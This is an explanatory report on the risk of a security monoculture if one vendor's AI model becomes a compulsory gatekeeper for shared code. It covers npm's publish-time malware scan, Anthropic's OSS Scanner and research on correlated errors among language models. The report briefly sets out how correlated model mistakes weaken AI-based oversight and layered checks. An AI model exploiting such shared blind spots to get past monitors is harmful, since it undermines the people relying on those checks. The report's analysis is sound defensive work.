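# Monoculture risk when one vendor's AI model becomes compulsory security infrastructure

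## AI security checks on shared code and how far they are compulsory

In software security, a monoculture exists when many parties depend on the same component, so that one fault in it affects them all. The component can be an operating system, a code library or a security tool. If thousands of companies rely on one scanner to catch malicious code, an attacker who learns to fool that scanner can attack all of them.

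AI models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have recently begun to find security flaws, review the changes that programmers propose, and look for malware in shared code. A model in this role may only advise, leaving programmers free to ignore its reports. It may also become part of a gatekeeper, which is a system, together with the body that runs it, that must approve code before other people can install, merge or sell it. A gatekeeper's check is compulsory when a publisher cannot skip it without leaving the ecosystem, whether the requirement comes from a platform, a contract or a law.

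Monoculture risk would be greatest if everyone's code had to be checked by one vendor's proprietary model. How close the software world is to that depends on what does the checking in each existing system and who can refuse the check.

### How shared code reaches its users

Programmers build most software from packages, bundles of code that other people have written for a particular job, such as handling dates or drawing charts. A package's author keeps its source code in a repository, often on the hosting site GitHub, where anyone may propose a change by opening a pull request. The maintainers, who run the project, review the proposal and either merge it into the code or reject it. They publish new versions to a registry, a public store from which developers install packages. The largest registry is npm, for JavaScript. In April 2026 GitHub, which runs npm, said that over 30,000 packages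 were published there each day.

A developer can install a package with one command. The package manager then downloads that package, the packages it depends on, and their dependencies in turn, so a single install may bring in code from a great many strangers. Often no person types the command, because build servers, which assemble and test software automatically, and AI coding agents also install packages.

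Attackers use the same route. In a July 2026 post, GitHub describes a common pattern. The attacker starts with a single project, either by tricking a maintainer into giving up a password or by exploiting a weakness in the project's automated workflows. The attacker then uses stolen credentials to publish an infected version under a name that users already trust. The infected version steals credentials from the people who install it, and the attacker uses those to infect more packages. Many packages run scripts during installation, which speeds up the process because the malware can act before the victim uses the package.

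Attacks on shared code vary widely in scale. After an outbreak of self-replicating malware in 2025, GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages from npm and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of it, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Other campaigns are small and slow, such as one described in Arghire's *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (2026), in which attackers had published eight malicious packages since August 2023.

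### Three jobs for a model

A model can check code when someone proposes a change, while the code sits in its repository, and when a finished package is on its way to users. It can look for malware, which is code written to do harm, or for vulnerabilities, which are usually honest mistakes that an attacker could exploit. For example, a program might accept more data than it has room to store.

GitHub's AI Scan is one example of a tool that reviews code changes. Zorz (2026) reports in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* that it checks every pull request for vulnerabilities in languages that GitHub's rule-based scanner does not cover, including PHP, Shell and COBOL. It can also scan a whole repository on demand, including code that maintainers merged long ago.

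Language models have advanced fastest at finding vulnerabilities in existing code. Traditional scanners compare code with a list of known bad patterns. Anthropic's Claude Security instead uses a model to follow how data moves between files and how the parts of a program interact. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the user receives an explanation of each finding, estimates of how likely it is to be real and how severe it is, steps to reproduce it, and instructions for a patch. The user must approve any change to the code.

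The monitoring company Datadog has described how it developed BewAIre, which it now uses to screen packages. Its engineers began with pull requests, sending each diff (the list of lines a change adds or removes) to a language model for a verdict. Large diffs caused problems, and stronger models gave better answers but cost more. When the engineers extended the system to whole packages, they combined several rounds of model evaluation with an investigation stage in which the model uses tools to examine the code further.

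Every checker makes two kinds of error. A miss passes harmful or vulnerable code as safe, which puts users at risk. A false alarm blocks legitimate code or flags it as harmful, which burdens authors and maintainers. A vendor can usually lower one error rate by letting the other rise, since a stricter scanner catches more malware but also blocks more legitimate releases.

Vendors can measure false alarms much more easily than misses. A person can count the wrong reports a scanner makes, but counting misses requires knowing about flaws it never reported. Benchmarks get around this by using code whose flaws the testers already know. On one of them, CyberGym, language models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). That still leaves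 up to 15% of the flaws in the test undetected.

### A ladder of compulsion

Checks on shared code differ in how much choice they leave. They can be sorted into five levels, from the weakest to the strongest:

- opt-in: the check runs only if the author or the user asks for it;
- default: the check runs unless somebody switches it off;
- required by a platform: a registry or hosting service applies the check to everyone who uses it;
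- required by a buyer or insurer: the check is a condition of a contract, and a supplier who refuses it loses the deal;
- required by law: a supplier who refuses it has to leave the market or break the law.

Most of the tools GitHub and Anthropic have announced are opt-in. GitHub's staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, holds a new npm version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, but only if maintainers turn the feature on. The malware alerts in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, are also opt-in.

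Two other changes from the summer of 2026 apply by default. Dependabot now waits three days after a new version of a package comes out before proposing the update, so that people have time to notice malware. Version 12 of npm refuses to run installation scripts unless the user approves them. Neither measure needs an AI model, and a check that does use one may still be easy to avoid.

GitHub's package firewall is harder to classify as optional or compulsory. It sits between a company's machines and the package registry, and it can block known malware, packages with critical vulnerabilities and versions that are too new. GitHub (2026) opened it to all Enterprise Cloud customers as a public preview in October. Each company chooses whether to use it and its administrators set the policy, so employees whose machines they have configured have less say. Package authors have no say in that choice.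 No rule obliges them to satisfy the firewall, but if most large companies adopted it with similar settings, a package that it blocked would still lose those users. A check can thus become compulsory in effect through the separate choices of many customers.

The firewall consults GitHub's Advisory Database, a catalogue of known vulnerabilities and malicious packages. In 2026 GitHub began importing malware reports from a shared list kept by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, more than half of the new npm reports on that list each month came from GitHub's own advisories, so its engineers filtered them out to avoid reimporting their own data. A company that checked npm packages against both lists, believing them independent, would often have been relying on GitHub's data for both checks.

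The hosting company Vercel now checks for blocked npm versions before and during installation in new builds on its service, according to its *Blocking malicious npm packages before and during installation*. npm itself is the most far-reaching example of a platform-level check.

### npm's publish-time scan

On 28 July 2026 GitHub announced that npm would scan every newly published package before anyone could install it. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, npm keeps each new version back during the scan, then releases it, holds it for manual review, or blocks it, depending on the result. The delay is typically around five minutes but can reach 15 minutes or more at peak times or for large packages, and GitHub does not guarantee these times. Until the version becomes available, its author cannot withdraw it or mark it as deprecated.

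If npm blocks a package, its author "may receive a notification with the option to appeal". GitHub sets no deadline for deciding appeals. If the finding is serious and confidence in it is high, GitHub may also take action against the author's account.

Scanners can mistake some legitimate packages for malware, such as tools for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its security) and programs that scramble code to make it hard to read. GitHub calls such content dual-use and is phasing in a requirement that authors declare it. They add a field to the package's description file and include a text file that explains what the code does and its legitimate purpose. They must also publish through a method that enforces two-factor authentication. A declaration does not guarantee publication and may lead to extra scans. It is also permanent, since npm rejects any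 later version that drops it. GitHub has been emailing authors whose packages it would otherwise block by default.

npm's scan is compulsory at the platform level. A JavaScript author who objects to it can only publish elsewhere, but JavaScript developers look for packages on npm.

GitHub does not describe the scanner in the announcement or in the longer post on supply chain attacks that it published the same day. The most detailed criticism comes from OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages. Its article *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* criticises GitHub for naming no engine or partner and publishing no catch rate or false-alarm rate. The article says the scanner is probably the one npm was already running. GitHub had stated in April that it scanned every package version for malware, so if so, the company has moved an existing check earlier.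 The article also infers from the five-minute delay that the scanner relies on fast static analysis, which means examining code without running it, and on signatures of known malware.

The inference about static analysis is a guess. Five minutes is too little time to run a suspicious program and observe it at length, but a language model could check a small package in that time, so the delay rules out neither static analysis nor a language model. GitHub has published nothing that shows whether the scan uses a language model.

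OpenSourceMalware also sees a contradiction over human review. GitHub said in April that a person confirmed each detection before the company acted, because a false-alarm rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. OpenSourceMalware argues that people cannot do this within five minutes, so the blocking must now be automatic. That may be right, but five minutes is GitHub's figure for the typical package, which is harmless. Packages that npm holds for manual review could wait far longer without changing that figure.

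The critic and GitHub agree that the check belongs at the registry, because only the registry can stop a malicious package before anyone can install it. Users try to block such packages later, with firewalls and waiting periods. The critic expects the scan to stop crude malware and copies of known attacks, but to miss packages whose first version is clean and whose harmful code arrives weeks later in an update. He also expects it to miss attacks in which the malicious file sits in the repository and never enters the package.

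One early case went worse than he predicted. On 7 September 2026, four packages carrying malware from a campaign in May appeared on npm within the same hour. A researcher at the security company Aikido spotted them because the malicious file was identical to the old one, with the same hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Identical copies are about the easiest thing for a scanner to find, and on OpenSourceMalware's show, presenter Paul McCarty asked npm for evidence that it was scanning at all. The damage was probably small, since the servers that collected the stolen data were already offline. GitHub gave no start date for the scan, so these packages may have passed through a weak scanner or arrived before the scan covered them.

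### Anthropic's OSS Scanner

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which takes a nearly opposite approach because it is voluntary and the models behind it are known. The service runs Anthropic's strongest Claude models on open-source projects for free and sends maintainers reports of suspected vulnerabilities. Each report includes an explanation of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and, where possible, a proposed fix. Maintainers have to apply, and according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the company accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and user security and usually turns away new ones. Members can pause the reports or leave.

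Anthropic no longer has a person check these reports before they go out, because people could not keep up. In the six months before the launch, its models produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, meaning suspected flaws awaiting human review, and people reviewed about 6,000 of them. Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates on its public dashboard on 2 November, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. If the two counts cover the same work, the reviewed share fell from about a fifth to about a sixth in under four weeks.

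The outside firms confirmed 6,009 of the findings they reviewed, or 94.2%. That rate slightly overstates how useful the findings are, because it includes real bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, 3,225 of them directly, without the independent check. To its knowledge, maintainers had patched 629, or 12%. That number will rise because patches take time, but the low share so far suggests that maintainers, like Anthropic's reviewers, have too little time to keep up with the findings. Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with the serious reports they receive.

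Anthropic had penetration testers assess 97 unreviewed findings of high or critical severity from an early version of the scanner, spread over 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 of them (88%) met the standard Anthropic applies to its normal, reviewed disclosures. Another 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, as saying that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov particularly valued reports that come with a working exploit, which an engineer can verify at once.

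The figures for false alarms are strong, but they come from a small sample that covers only severe findings. Anthropic concedes that reports can overstate severity or misjudge a project's security assumptions. There is no corresponding figure for missed vulnerabilities, and a miss would matter more if users began to treat a clean scan as proof of safety. They have little reason to do so at present, because OSS Scanner issues no certificate. A project can also ignore every report without delaying its next release.

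### Other services and the models behind them

Anthropic runs several programmes alongside OSS Scanner. In August 2026 it widened access to a more powerful model, Mythos 5, for the security teams of large companies, on the condition that people review the results (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*). In October it began a programme for critical infrastructure such as power and water. Its partners include the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Dragos, and the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

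OpenAI launched its own security tool, Aardvark, in late 2025, and TechInformed reports that Amazon and Microsoft have deployed AI agents internally to find and repair vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives defenders access to its models. Its first group included the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, according to a notice on Socket's site above Gooding (2026), *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. Google announced Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, in November 2024, according to a commenter on Hacker News.

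A customer therefore has a choice of products, but that may not prevent a monoculture. The lists of partners include established security companies that build on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so two scanners with different names may use the same model. A customer who buys both may get less variety than expected.

GitHub's security researchers recommend running their open-source framework for finding vulnerabilities several times with models from different vendors, such as OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One reason to repeat a scan is that a language model can give different answers to the same question.

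### Requirements that name a vendor

At the upper levels of the ladder, a bank could refuse software from any supplier whose code had not passed a scan by a particular model. An insurer could make the same scan a condition of cover against hacking, and a legislature could require it for medical devices. These examples are hypothetical, and none of the services described above depends on such a requirement. The closest example in Johnson's report is Anthropic's statement that it has offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states, which can decline. Contracts and insurance terms are often private, so a requirement could exist without being noticed.

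So far, no security check in use is both compulsory and known to run on a particular vendor's model. npm's scan is compulsory, but GitHub has not disclosed what engine it runs on. OSS Scanner and Claude Security run on Anthropic's models, but their users chose them. When Anthropic introduced the forerunner of Claude Security in early 2026, it predicted that AI would soon scan "a significant share of the world's code", which could happen without the scans being compulsory.

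## The monoculture argument and its premises

The worry about monocultures in computing is much older than AI code scanners. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. In 2003, security specialists applied the idea to Microsoft Windows. Over the next few years, critics raised objections that are also relevant to a shared AI model.

### The 2003 case against Windows

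In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that nearly all personal computers ran one operating system and therefore had the same weaknesses. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They mainly feared cascade failure, in which each captured computer attacks others. Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), had recently spread this way. The worms could spread with little guesswork about the next target because it was almost certain to resemble the last one.

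Spare machines offer little protection against such an attack. A backup generator helps when the main one breaks down by chance, but a backup computer running the same software is vulnerable to the same worm. Geer and colleagues therefore distinguished redundancy (having more of the same thing) from diversification (having different kinds).

Besides its popularity, the authors blamed Microsoft for tying its programs closely to Windows and to one another, which made it hard for customers to leave and made the software more complex. The authors estimated that Microsoft's systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones. That figure deserves little weight, since they derived it from the amount of code and a rule of thumb about complexity, without counting flaws.

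As a remedy, "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government. It also called for Microsoft to publish the technical details that competitors needed to make compatible products. The paper conceded that its reasoning would apply to any company with similar dominance, and that splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company would achieve little, because customers would then depend on two monopolies.

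The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade body whose members included competitors of Microsoft, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003). The association said the authors reached their conclusions independently. Geer's employer, the security company @Stake, said it had not approved the report, and Geer lost his job there.

### Objections, and the Air Force's single configuration

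In *Monoculture* (2003), a pair of short articles, Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that diversity has a cost. His example was an airline, which standardises its fleet despite the risk of a shared design defect because a uniform fleet is cheaper to buy, operate and maintain. Bradner (2004) accepted that monocultures were dangerous but saw no way to avoid them. If an organisation's machines ran ten unrelated operating systems, any one flaw would put only about 10% of them at risk, but he doubted that anyone could name more than three suitable systems.

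Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later found fault with it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still thought monocultures dangerous, but pointed out that computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. The Storm worm, for example, infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than one billion machines it might have reached. Schneier also thought that two systems were little better than one. This counts against the proposed 50% limit, since a flaw in either system could still bring down half the computers at once.

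The closest precedent for a compulsory monoculture came from the US Air Force, which decided that all its new desktop computers must run virtually the same software. In October 2007 Ken Birman and Fred B. Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop on the plan. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported the results, which depended on the kind of attack:

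- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one secure configuration for everybody.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because every machine has the same errors.
- Trust attacks start from one captured machine and exploit the trust that others on its network place in it. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can choose whichever machine is easiest to break into.

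The workshop report advised the Air Force to go ahead, since configuration attacks were probably the most common. It also advised adding artificial diversity to defend against technology attacks. Artificial diversity means automatically making random changes to each copy of a program without changing what it does. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at unpredictable locations in memory. An attack that relied on finding something at a fixed location would then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it.

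In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider called the usual view of monocultures oversimplified and misleading, and judged a monoculture with automated diversity to be a very sensible defence. The earlier workshop report warned of a serious risk if the Air Force adopted the monoculture without further protection. It acknowledged that randomisation works only some of the time and turns break-ins into outages, and the participants had no data on how common each kind of attack was. Geer took Microsoft's decision to add randomisation to Vista as "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

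Only half of this defence carries over easily to AI scanners. A single model that experts configure and maintain could spare thousands of small projects from setting up scanners badly. But randomising memory doesn't change a program's output, and malware that gets past a scanner exploits that output. For a similar benefit, a vendor would have to vary the scanner's judgement, for instance by using models that reason differently.

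### The argument in five premises

Applied to a security model, the argument has five premises. Each is a factual claim that evidence could defeat.

1. Many parties depend on one component. An inventory of the models behind existing gatekeepers would refute this if it turned up many unrelated ones. At present nobody outside GitHub can complete such an inventory, because GitHub has not disclosed what npm's scan runs on.
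2. A fault in the component reaches all of them at once. This would be false if malware that fooled the model usually harmed only a few users, because the rest had other defences. The Storm worm is evidence of that kind for operating systems. A scan at a registry leaves less room for luck, since one verdict decides whether anyone can install the package.
3. Simultaneous losses cost more than the same losses spread out. Records of past incidents would count against this if the cost per victim stayed level or fell as the number of victims rose.
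4. A workable alternative exists. The premise fails if the other available checkers are much less accurate, cost too much or miss the same malware. Researchers have begun to measure how often different models miss the same flaws.
5. Compulsion removes the parties' power to diversify. This would be wrong if projects kept using other scanners alongside the compulsory one. It would also matter little if most of them had chosen the same model before anyone required it.

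If all five premises hold, requiring one vendor's model creates a risk that its average accuracy does not measure. The first three alone show only that a monoculture is dangerous. Without an alternative, that danger is a reason to improve the model and prepare for its failure, not to replace it.

A monoculture can arise without compulsion. Windows, for example, became dominant through free choices, without a law requiring it. A compulsory check also leaves projects free to run a second scanner, which may catch what the first one misses. But a second scanner does not help with false alarms, because if the compulsory one blocks a legitimate package, approval from other scanners will not get it published. Compulsion therefore restricts diversification against false alarms much more than against misses, although a project with little money or time may run only the required check.

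### A thousand projects

Whether losses do more damage when they happen at once depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose each of 1,000 software projects has a 1% chance this year of a serious failure because its scanner misses malicious code. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether or not the failures are correlated.

If the projects fail independently, the number of failures will usually be close to 10. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The chance of more than 20 failures is under 0.2%.

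If all 1,000 projects use the same scanner and the only possible fault affects them all, there is a 99% chance that no project fails and a 1% chance that every project does. The average number of failures is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 99.

Real cases probably lie between these two. If the correlation between any two projects' failures is r, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999r). A correlation of only 0.01, too weak to notice between two projects, raises the standard deviation across a thousand projects from about 3 to about 10.

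A wider spread does not by itself increase the average loss. If each failure costs $10,000 regardless of how many others occur, the expected cost is $100,000 in both cases. The spread matters when the cost per failure rises with the number of failures, as when repair teams are scarce.

If the available teams can clean up 20 projects a week and failures are independent, they will almost certainly finish within a week, even if all the failures happen at once. The expected disruption is then about 10 project-weeks. If all 1,000 projects fail together, the cleanup takes 50 weeks and the average project waits about 25, for a total of about 25,500 project-weeks. Even at a probability of 1%, that outcome contributes 255 project-weeks to the expected disruption. The expected disruption is therefore about 25 times as high for the same average number of failures.

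Insurers face a similar problem because they rely on customers not all claiming at once. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen warned in a study that a shared AI weakness could lead to claims from businesses in quite different markets. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study drew on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, and did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

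When several failures share a cause, one investigation may be enough for all of them. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed exploiting this by having many copies of the same program watch for attacks and alert one another. A scanner's vendor could likewise correct a missed detection for every customer with one update, but the update would not clean machines the malware had already reached or replace the passwords it had stolen. A shortage of repair teams therefore matters most for damage that has to be undone project by project.

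A monoculture can be safer when a single failure is enough to cause disaster. Suppose all 1,000 projects are parts of one product, and an attacker who corrupts any of them controls the whole. If the parts fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If they fully share one fault, the chance is 1%. This is an extreme version of the trust attack that worried the Air Force's advisers, and it is relevant to modern software because one program often depends on hundreds of packages.

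The examples also assume that the chance of failure is 1% whichever scanner people use, though it would probably differ. Geer argued in 2003 that Microsoft's near-monopoly attracted nearly all the attacks, and criminals would have a similar reason to study a scanner that guarded everyone's code. But a vendor with so many customers could also afford to invest more in protecting them. In the repair example, the shared scanner's chance of failure would have to fall from 1% to about 0.04% for its expected disruption to match that of the independent scanners.

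### Concentration, lock-in and single points of failure

People often use "monoculture" loosely for several conditions that can occur separately.

Market concentration means a few companies make most of the sales. Concentration often produces a monoculture, but dozens of small, competing security companies could also produce one if they all built on the same model.

Vendor lock-in means switching to another supplier would be difficult or expensive. A company may be locked into accounting software that nobody else uses, which is a problem for that company but not a monoculture. A widely used free code library can be a monoculture even if each user could replace it in an afternoon. Lock-in does make a monoculture last longer, because customers cannot leave quickly once they discover a fault.

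A single point of failure is a part with no backup, whose breakdown stops the whole system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase for society's reliance on a small number of AI models, where a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. A system in which a common fault can spread this way is a monoculture, and it needs a different remedy from a single point of failure. A second data centre protects a scanning service's customers from an outage at the first, but if both run the same model, malware that gets past one will usually get past the other.

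### Hard cases for the definition

Many definitions of a monoculture refer to identical software. Schneider and Lala (2009), for example, describe one as a large fraction of computers running the same software. This definition works well for copies of Windows, but AI models can be related without being identical, so it is more useful to ask which faults the parties share.

If a vendor checks code with several different models that miss different malware, its customers avoid a monoculture in missed malware but still have one for outages, price rises and break-ins at the vendor, any of which could affect all the models at once. The models may also be more alike than they look. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists several things that AI systems can share, including training data, an ancestor model, training methods and the surrounding tools. Models from one vendor may well share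 most of these.

The opposite case is a group of competing vendors whose models were all trained on the outputs of the same "teacher" model, a process called distillation. An outage at one vendor would leave the others running, and customers could use the competition to negotiate prices. But if the teacher failed to recognise a certain kind of malware, the models trained on its outputs might all miss it too, and customers would then have a monoculture in detection failures despite having several suppliers.

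Models can share flaws without a common teacher. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found the same types of flaw in programs that three models wrote from identical prompts. The study covers writing code rather than checking it, but it shows why a different brand name is weak evidence of independence. Ghanem proposes treating independence as a property of a pair of systems and measuring it. One test is whether an AI reviewer misses a larger share of the flaws in a particular model's code than in code from other sources.

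A published standard can also give competing products the same weakness. Suppose a law let projects choose any scanner that met a common standard, and twenty companies sold one. A programming error in one product would affect only its own customers, but if the standard left out a type of attack, all twenty products could meet it and still miss that attack. Schneider's workshop report therefore counts standards as a form of monoculture, though it says the Air Force would be foolish to abandon them. Computers need common rules to communicate, but scanners have less need to agree, so a law could set a minimum that every product must meet and leave vendors free to look for other attacks.

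## Shared blind spots: how often models miss the same flaw

A second scanner protects users only if it catches malware that the first one misses. That depends on how accurate the two scanners are and how often they fail together. Failures are correlated when systems fail on the same input more often than they would if they failed independently. Researchers have measured this correlation in programs written by people and, more recently, in language models, but seldom in security checks.

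### The chance that two checkers both miss

Suppose that each of two checkers misses a share p of malicious packages, and that the correlation between their misses is r. If r is 0, the checkers are independent, and a miss by one is no guide to what the other will do. If r is 1, they always miss the same packages. The chance that both miss a given malicious package is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first part, p², is the chance for independent checkers. The second part is the covariance, which is what correlation adds.

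If two checkers each miss 5% of malicious packages and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.05² = 0.25% of them. If the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.4, that adds 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.9%, so both miss 2.15%, which is 8.6 times the rate for independent checkers.

Out of 10,000 malicious packages, one such checker would miss 500. If either of two checkers can block a package, 25 would get past an independent pair and 215 would get past the correlated pair. The second checker in the correlated pair is still useful, since it catches 57% of what the first misses, but a registry that assumed independence would expect it to catch 95%.

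| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 5% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |

Wrongly assuming that checkers miss flaws independently is more misleading when the checkers are more accurate. If two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.4, both miss the same flaw about 41 times as often as independence predicts when each misses 1% of flaws, and 8.6 times as often when each misses 5%. Correlations between pairs don't determine how often three or more checkers all miss at once, so those cases need a longer formula.

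### Why separately built programs fail together

Long before language models existed, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority is very rarely wrong.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random inputs. Versions failed together more often than their individual failure rates predicted, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent at the 99% confidence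 level.

A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published the explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 10% of malicious packages are hard to recognise, and that two checkers each miss half of these, at random and independently of each other, and none of the rest. Each checker then misses 5% of all malicious packages, but both miss 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent across all malicious packages. The correlation between their misses is about 0.47, even though the two checkers share no components.

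In Eckhardt and Lee's model, if versions fail with average probability p, the chance that two fail together is p² plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. The variance is zero, and the failures independent, only if every input is equally hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later showed that versions built by deliberately different methods could in principle fail together less often than independent ones, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

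In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 preliminary tests, and 27 of those programs then made no errors on a million inputs. If the other 21 had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

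Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions tested the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. The students' shared failures in 1986 had also come mainly from geometry, which fits the idea that some inputs are hard for everyone. The replication covers only one specification. Despite the shared failures, majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds.

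### Shared errors in language models

Language models have more in common than students at two universities, since many of them learn from the same web pages and public code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the models' mistakes are. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description.

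Each Helm question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same answer a third of the time if they picked at random. They did so about 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Part of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

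Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A customer who bought both for variety would have gotten almost no variety on these questions.

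The 60% figure cannot be used as r in the joint-miss formula. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the formula requires a measure of how often both are wrong. The figure would be meaningless for a scanner that can only pass or block a package, because two scanners that both wrongly pass a package always give the same answer.

A measure from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, comes closer to what the formula needs. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree simply because both are usually right. If they are independent, both are right on 81% of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. The measure subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the most that could remain:

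(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models in fact agree on 91% of the questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. The full version, called CAPA, also accounts for each model's confidence and which wrong answer it gives. When two checkers have the same error rate and give only yes-or-no verdicts, the formula gives exactly r. Researchers could therefore calculate r for two malware scanners from their verdicts on a set of known malicious packages.

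Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

As models improve, their mistakes can become more similar while joint misses become rarer, because better models also make fewer mistakes. If each checker's miss rate falls from 5% to 1% while the correlation between their misses, r, doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance that both miss a flaw falls from 2.15% to about 0.8%. But the second checker becomes less useful, catching only about 20% of what the first one misses, down from 57%.

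The trend may not extend to programming either. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages, and recorded which tests each solution failed. About 66% of pairs of solutions failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the share rose to 72%. But the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, perhaps because weaker models fall back on the same generic solutions.

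The overlap was largest between solutions from the same model. Voting among five solutions from one model achieved 24% of the improvement in reliability that independence would have allowed, compared with 44% for groups that included at least two models. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference.

These results do not flatly contradict those of Kim and Goel, because choosing a wrong answer from a list differs from writing a program that breaks on certain inputs. Both tasks also differ from checking code, so it remains unclear whether scanners will increasingly miss the same flaws as they improve.

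### Overlap in finding vulnerabilities

Few studies have compared which vulnerabilities different models find, and there appears to be no published value of r for any pair of AI package scanners. The closest measurement is in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), which tested 24 combinations of a model and its supporting software on a real program that passes requests to language models. The program's vulnerabilities were not public at the time, so the models could not recall published reports of them. Each combination scanned the code twice, and the researchers confirmed 265 distinct security flaws.

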